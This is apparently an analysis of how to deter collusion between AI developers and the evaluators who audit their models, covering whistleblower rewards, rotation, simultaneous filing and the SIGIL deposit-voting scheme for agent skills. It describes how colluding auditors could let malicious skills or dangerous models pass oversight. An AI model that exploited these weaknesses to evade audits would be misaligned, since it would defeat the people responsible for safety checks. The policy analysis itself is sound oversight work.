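Paying the developer when its project fails an audit weakens its reason to obey the rules. In one version, protecting local wildlife costs the developer £2m and cuts the chance of damaging evidence from 35% to 10%. The developer will protect the wildlife only if its average prize is no more than £2.1m. The regulator can keep the prize within that limit by skewing the draw in the auditor's favour, which raises the total cost by only 1%.

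In the invented release, the prizes would average about $50m for each flaw reported, or $4m per audit. That is half the cost of offering the auditor $100m, but few regulators would be willing to pay a developer millions because its model had proved dangerous. The scheme also works only if neither side believes what the other says about its number. Stapenhurst and Clausen would issue fake numbers as well, so that showing one proved nothing, but people who have worked together for years may trust each other anyway. A small evaluator might also prefer a certain $50m bribe to a gamble with a slightly higher average payout. Larger prizes could offset this, but they would make the scheme more expensive.

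### Confessions and whistleblowers

One party may confess even after agreeing to collude. Competition authorities encourage this among companies that fix prices by letting the first to confess escape its fine. Maria Bigoni and colleagues (2012), in *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust*, tested this approach in a laboratory market where participants could agree to keep prices high. Fines alone led to fewer cartels but higher prices in those that formed, because participants punished partners who undercut them by reporting them, even at a cost to themselves. Leniency deterred more cartels but made the remaining ones more stable. When participants could earn a reward for reporting, prices fell to the competitive level.

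If this carries over to audits, leniency without a reward might leave a few lasting collusive arrangements, in which each side is kept loyal by what the other could reveal. This is especially worrying when the same organisations deal with each other every year.

A reward for exposing a hidden flaw deters collusion more when more people know about the flaw. Suppose 20 people at the developer and the evaluator know, and the regulator offers $5m to the first who proves it. Each person would want at least $5m to stay silent, so buying everyone's silence would cost at least $100m, the full value of the release. The regulator would pay at most $5m. If only two people knew, their silence would cost $10m. A regulator could therefore make collusion more expensive by requiring several members of the audit team to see the raw test records and sign the report.

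In *Letting the Briber Go Free*, Klaus Abbink and colleagues (2014) studied officials who demand bribes for services people are entitled to, which is closer to extortion by an auditor. In their experiment, giving the payer immunity could reduce such demands considerably, but it worked less well when the payer had little to gain from reporting or the official could retaliate.

Retaliation is also the main problem for AI whistleblowers. Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2014), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, show that a regulator can expose its informants by responding too directly to their tips. If it investigates only after a tip, any developer under investigation knows that somebody talked, and the threat of punishment can then silence everyone. The regulator therefore has to investigate some cases without a tip too. Suppose one audit in 20 produces a tip, and the regulator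 investigates all of those and a random 15% of the others. A developer under investigation can then infer only a 26% chance that there was an informant.

Even so, it may be easy to guess who talked if only three people had access to the logs. The three dismissals at OpenAI in October, whatever the reason for them, won't have encouraged anyone to report collusion. The reward has to be large enough to replace years of salary. An evaluator that reports its own collusion also risks losing invitations from every other developer.

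### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Tacit collusion depends on the auditor's hope of coming back, so a fixed final year weakens it. If five evaluators rotated among five developers every year, each would return to the same developer after five years. At a 10% interest rate, a five-year delay reduces the present value of $6m in future work to about $3.7m. In the repeat-business example, this lowers the expected cost of reporting a flaw from $4.8m to about $3m, roughly equal to the expected penalty for hiding it.

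The new auditor may also find what the old one hid, though the developer can quietly fix the flaw before the changeover. But there are only a few developers, so the next one the old auditor works with may have heard how strict it was. Embedded evaluators need time to learn how a developer works, so a single term of several years, followed by an equally long break, would probably suit AI audits better than annual rotation.

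Cooling-off periods stop auditors from taking a job with a company they have recently audited. They make a promised job less valuable as a bribe, because the developer has more time to go back on the promise. But if the employee in the earlier example had to wait two years for the $2m job, and thought there was only a 50% chance that the developer would keep its promise, the offer would still have an expected value of $1m, far more than the bonus at risk.

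Long bans would also shrink the supply of evaluators. A much less burdensome rule would require anyone discussing a job with a developer to leave that developer's audit immediately. This rule would have covered the METR case that Bak-Coleman describes.

### Filing with the government and the developer together

If a developer sees a report before the regulator does, it knows which findings it would be paying to change. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would have to send each assessment to the regulator and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If the IVO later decided that a favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to tell both. A danger that looked imminent would have to be reported to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

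These rules wouldn't prevent the IVO and the developer from making a deal while the IVO was still writing its report. The IVO has to discuss its evidence with the developer to avoid mistakes, and it can put off reaching a conclusion. The regulator could make secret changes riskier by requiring the IVO to file its test results automatically as it produces them.

The bill also gives the developer and the IVO a chance to bargain after the report is filed. The developer has 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO then has seven days to say whether those plans are adequate. The IVO sends this opinion to the developer, which passes it on to the regulator. Even if the developer could no longer suppress a bad finding, it could still seek a generous opinion of its plans. Simultaneous filing should apply to this opinion too.

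The annual audit for the wider group of developers doesn't have this protection. The auditor gives its report to the developer, which has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the regulator.

The same bill gives IVOs unusually broad protection from lawsuits. Victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. If a bribed IVO passed a model that then caused $2bn of purely financial damage in a cyberattack, the victims couldn't recover anything from the IVO. It could still lose its licence, but the immunity removes one of the outside losses that deter collusion. Congress could keep the protection for honest mistakes and withdraw it for any loss caused by a bribe.

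### Deposits that dissenters forfeit

*Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) proposes SIGIL, a scheme for checking "skills", packages of instructions and tools that people add to AI agents. At least five auditors put down a deposit and vote on whether a skill is safe. Each vote counts in proportion to the auditor's reputation, and a skill passes with 60% of the weighted vote. Auditors who agree with the outcome earn a reward, and those who disagree lose twice the standard reward from their deposits.

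If an approved skill later proves malicious, the auditors who approved it pay a penalty. The person who exposed the skill receives 30% of the penalty, the auditors who voted against approval share 40%, and the scheme's treasury keeps the rest.

Shen and colleagues simulated 600 rounds with 15 honest and five malicious auditors. Fully honest auditors grew their starting balance of 100 credits to 189. Those who voted correctly only 30% of the time lost everything, and those who cheated in half their audits fell to 35 credits. In another simulation, accuracy improved over 100 rounds even when 20% to 40% of the auditors colluded.

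These results depend on an honest majority. The 600-round simulation rewards correct votes, but the actual scheme rewards votes that match the outcome. These are the same only if the majority is right. If five auditors with equal reputations are drawn at random from a group of 20, colluders get a majority about 7% of the time when the group includes five of them, and about 30% of the time when it includes eight. A colluding majority could approve a bad skill and take the honest auditors' deposits. Reputation should reduce this risk over time, but only if the outcomes that build reputations are mostly right.

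Like peer prediction, the scheme can punish a specialist who finds a flaw that the others miss. In the simulation, a specialist who votes against the skill immediately loses 1.12 credits, while one who goes along with the others earns 0.56. Counting the later penalties and the dissenter's share of them, the specialist benefits from voting honestly only if the flaw has at least a 58% chance of coming to light. Reputation gains would lower that threshold somewhat.

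The proof that honesty is the best strategy also assumes that nobody will pay a bribe larger than the deposit at risk. That may be reasonable for a small software package, but a frontier developer with $100m at stake could easily offer a bribe larger than any deposit most evaluators could afford. Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL's security checks on 1,079 skills, and a market of that size could support many auditors. A frontier audit may have only two or three qualified candidates, and if there are three, any two who collude form a majority.

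### What suits a small field

Simultaneous filing is the easiest measure to recommend for frontier AI, because it needs no extra auditors and works even if the two sides know each other well. Whistleblower rewards also fit reasonably well, because developers employ many people who could expose a hidden flaw, even if few outside auditors exist. Rewards can also prompt people to disclose findings that never got into a report.

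Second audits would also help, but the regulator should use a checker that doesn't depend on developers for work, such as a government laboratory. The checker could concentrate on the most valuable releases that passed their first audit, where the temptation to collude is greatest. The regulator could also use fake bribes and unpredictable scrutiny, although neither would work well if auditors and developers could guess when they were being tested.

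These measures do little about an evaluator that goes easy on a developer to stay on good terms with it. Such an evaluator may have nothing to confess and no bribe to refuse, and it can still file a mild report with both parties on time. Assigning evaluators by lot addresses this problem more directly, but where only one evaluator has the necessary skills, the regulator may have to pay to train a second.
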